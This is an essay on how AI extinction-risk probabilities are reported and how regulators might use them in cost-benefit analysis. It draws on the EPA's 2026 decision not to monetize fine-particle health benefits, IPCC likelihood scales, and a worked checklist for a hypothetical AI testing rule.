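Readers often see a forecast without its range. For example, people usually quote the median AI expert's 3 percent chance of extinction from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament without mentioning that the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25 percent to 12 percent.

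People who repeat an estimate can also misstate the period it covers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent within a decade. A week later, in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted him accurately but then described the estimate as a forecast for 2030. Shortening the period to about four years raises the implied risk from about 1 percent a year to more than 2 percent. Shendruk made this error in an article warning readers about such figures, so an agency should expect its own figures to be misreported in the same way.

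Other writers worried about how giving a number affects the standing of the people who give it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks most people who hear 10 percent from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the practice as making up a number to avoid a complicated question. Wright (2026) called p(doom), the usual shorthand for such estimates, "vibes masquerading as science" in a Gizmodo headline.

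These articles show that an unexplained number can attract ridicule, but nobody seems to have measured whether researchers lost the public's trust. A researcher who refuses to give any number may also lose some trust. The risk is probably smaller for researchers who publish their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency, but they advise policymakers to ignore surveys that only report totals.

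Researchers can also damage their credibility by judging whether the risks they estimate are acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only quantify risks, and the public and its representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies and safety organizations now make that decision themselves, partly on the basis of speculative risks. On Starr's view, a researcher may tell an agency that a disaster has a 1 percent chance, but has no special authority to say that 1 percent is too high.

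### The case for giving a number

The usual defense of giving regulators probabilities is that a decision implies one whether or not anyone states it. Suppose officials agree that a catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm, and that a testing rule would remove 8 percent of the risk and cost about $500 million a year. On cost-benefit grounds, adopting the rule implies that the annual chance of the catastrophe is above about 3.1 percent, and rejecting it implies that the chance is lower.

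That doesn't quite show that researchers must provide a probability. Officials only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 3.1 percent, which is the idea behind break-even analysis, and they may also have legal or political reasons for their choice. But they would have to make that judgment somehow, and it would be odd not to ask the people who study the subject.

Words are a poor substitute for probabilities because people understand them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If an agency calls an AI disaster "unlikely", one reader may think of 20 percent and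 another of one in a million, and that difference would determine the result of almost any cost-benefit analysis.

People can still misunderstand each other when they use numbers. Khan's 15 percent seemed low to her and alarming to many others. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That may well happen with a speech or an interview, but in an impact assessment an analyst multiplies the probability by the harm, and anyone can repeat the calculation with a different probability.

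*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) is a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful even for rare or unique events and can help with policy. The paper presents them as an addition to scenario planning and other verbal descriptions, and as a way to hold people accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress well.

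The two sides mostly agree about forecasting AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the question has a clear answer. It is harder to hold forecasters accountable for predictions of catastrophe, because nobody can check most of those predictions for decades.

The remaining argument is that if an assessment lists costs in dollars but gives no figure for the main benefit, readers may treat that benefit as zero. A 2026 decision about air pollution is an example.

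### The EPA and fine particles

The EPA put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles in its January 2026 gas turbine rule. In its analysis of the rule, the agency argued that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). It objected to single estimates and to the shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average health benefit, even though the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. The agency said it would keep counting tons and would resume estimating benefits in dollars once it was confident in its models.

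In December 2024, the EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule with health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News (*EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*). An EPA spokesperson told Axios that declining to monetize a health effect does not mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

The agency was much more willing to estimate uncertain costs. It had no cost data on the pollution controls that smaller turbines would use, so it substituted the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. It assumed that companies would build two to four highly efficient turbines every five years, and it counted thirty years of fuel savings for each one at a single assumed gas price. It calculated from these inputs that the rule would save $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate.

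Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out this imbalance and disputes the agency's account of its past practice. For decades the agency had published confidence bounds, sensitivity tests and, for deaths from fine particles, separate results from two large studies.

Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, argues that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that it is zero. Officials would learn more from even a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion than from no figure. Robinson also cites the 2024 air quality standard for fine particles. The agency's central estimates for 2032 were $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits, so the benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of about 37 before the standard stopped being worthwhile.

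*Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) agrees with the agency that past analyses tended to exaggerate these benefits, but rejects removing them altogether. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that the agency also left out health benefits when it finalized standards for waste incinerators and when it proposed looser controls on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen used to sterilize equipment.

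The decision shows that an official can use the charge of false precision against well-studied numbers as easily as against guesses. That doesn't mean AI forecasts deserve as much trust as air pollution estimates. One of the two mortality studies behind the 2024 turbine proposal covered 68.5 million Medicare patients. Evidence like that would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it consists of past cases, while a probability of extinction by AI would still fail. An agency that wants to leave out uncertain benefits should therefore have to state its standard of evidence and apply it to costs as well.

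### Ranges, scales and partial estimates

The simplest compromise between giving a single probability and giving none is to give a range, as long as the researcher explains what it covers. "0.1 to 3 percent" could be the lowest and highest answers from a panel, the middle half of the answers, or one expert's own uncertainty. An analyst would use each differently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, rates likelihood and confidence separately. It defines its likelihood terms numerically, so "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very unlikely" means at most 10 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1 percent. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers still interpreted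 the likelihood terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

The confidence scale would suit AI risk well. An agency could report a 1 percent yearly probability "with low confidence" because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. The likelihood scale would be much less useful, because most estimates of catastrophe would fall in its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely". That category includes yearly probabilities of both 1 percent and 0.005 percent, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of 200.

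The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research that Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of some thirty governments, describes risks mostly in words. Its 2026 edition covers the evidence for each risk and the disagreements among experts, but doesn't adopt a probability of catastrophe. This is sensible for a report that has to represent the views of many experts, and the descriptions can help an agency decide which harms to assess. But the agency also needs a probability to multiply by $200 billion, and would have to get it elsewhere.

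Researchers can also give conditional estimates, which hold only if something else is true. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute published separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and the Delphi study includes estimates that assume reasonable mitigation. MIT Sloan reports that even with this mitigation, the experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Conditional estimates show where people disagree. Two experts with very different overall probabilities may agree about what would happen under rapid progress and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is.

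The most cautious option is for researchers to estimate only what can be tested, such as how often tests detect a dangerous capability and how long safeguards withstand skilled attackers. The objections about past cases and track records are weakest here, because other researchers can repeat the experiments. If the measurements supported an 8 percent reduction in risk, officials would know that the testing rule needs a baseline above 3.1 percent a year. They would still have to judge whether the baseline is that high, but they would have to defend only one guess instead of three.

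### What a usable estimate includes

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. A cost-benefit analysis needs a little more. Hubinger's post gave an outcome and a period, but no baseline, upper limit or method, and no policy whose effect an agency could assess.

Small ambiguities in wording can also change an estimate substantially. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct for a fall of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were 5 percent and mathematicians removed 0.1 percent of it, the figure would be about 410,000.

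The checklist below uses invented answers for the testing rule.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens, where, and how much harm it does | An AI-assisted attack that does about $200 billion of harm in the United States |
| Period | The dates, and whether the probability is yearly or for the whole period | Each year from 2027 to 2036 |
| Baseline | The laws and voluntary measures expected without the rule | Current law, with developers running half of the tests anyway |
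| Rule | The version assessed, and how many developers will comply | Tests before every release of a frontier model, with full compliance by American developers |
| Range | Low, central and high values for the risk reduction, and what they represent | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points a year: the lowest, median and highest of twelve experts' answers |
| Method | Who made the estimate, how the agency chose them, and which inputs they measured or guessed | Separate interviews; measured detection rates for the tests, judgment for everything else |
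| What would change it | Evidence that would move the estimate, and by how much | Halve the reduction if an open-weight model gains the same capability |

With these answers, the median estimate of the rule's benefit is $100 million a year, and the estimates range from $20 million to $600 million. The benefit covers the rule's $500 million cost only near the top of that range. If an open-weight model with the same capability appeared, the highest estimate would fall to $300 million, so the rule would fail a cost-benefit test on every expert's figures.
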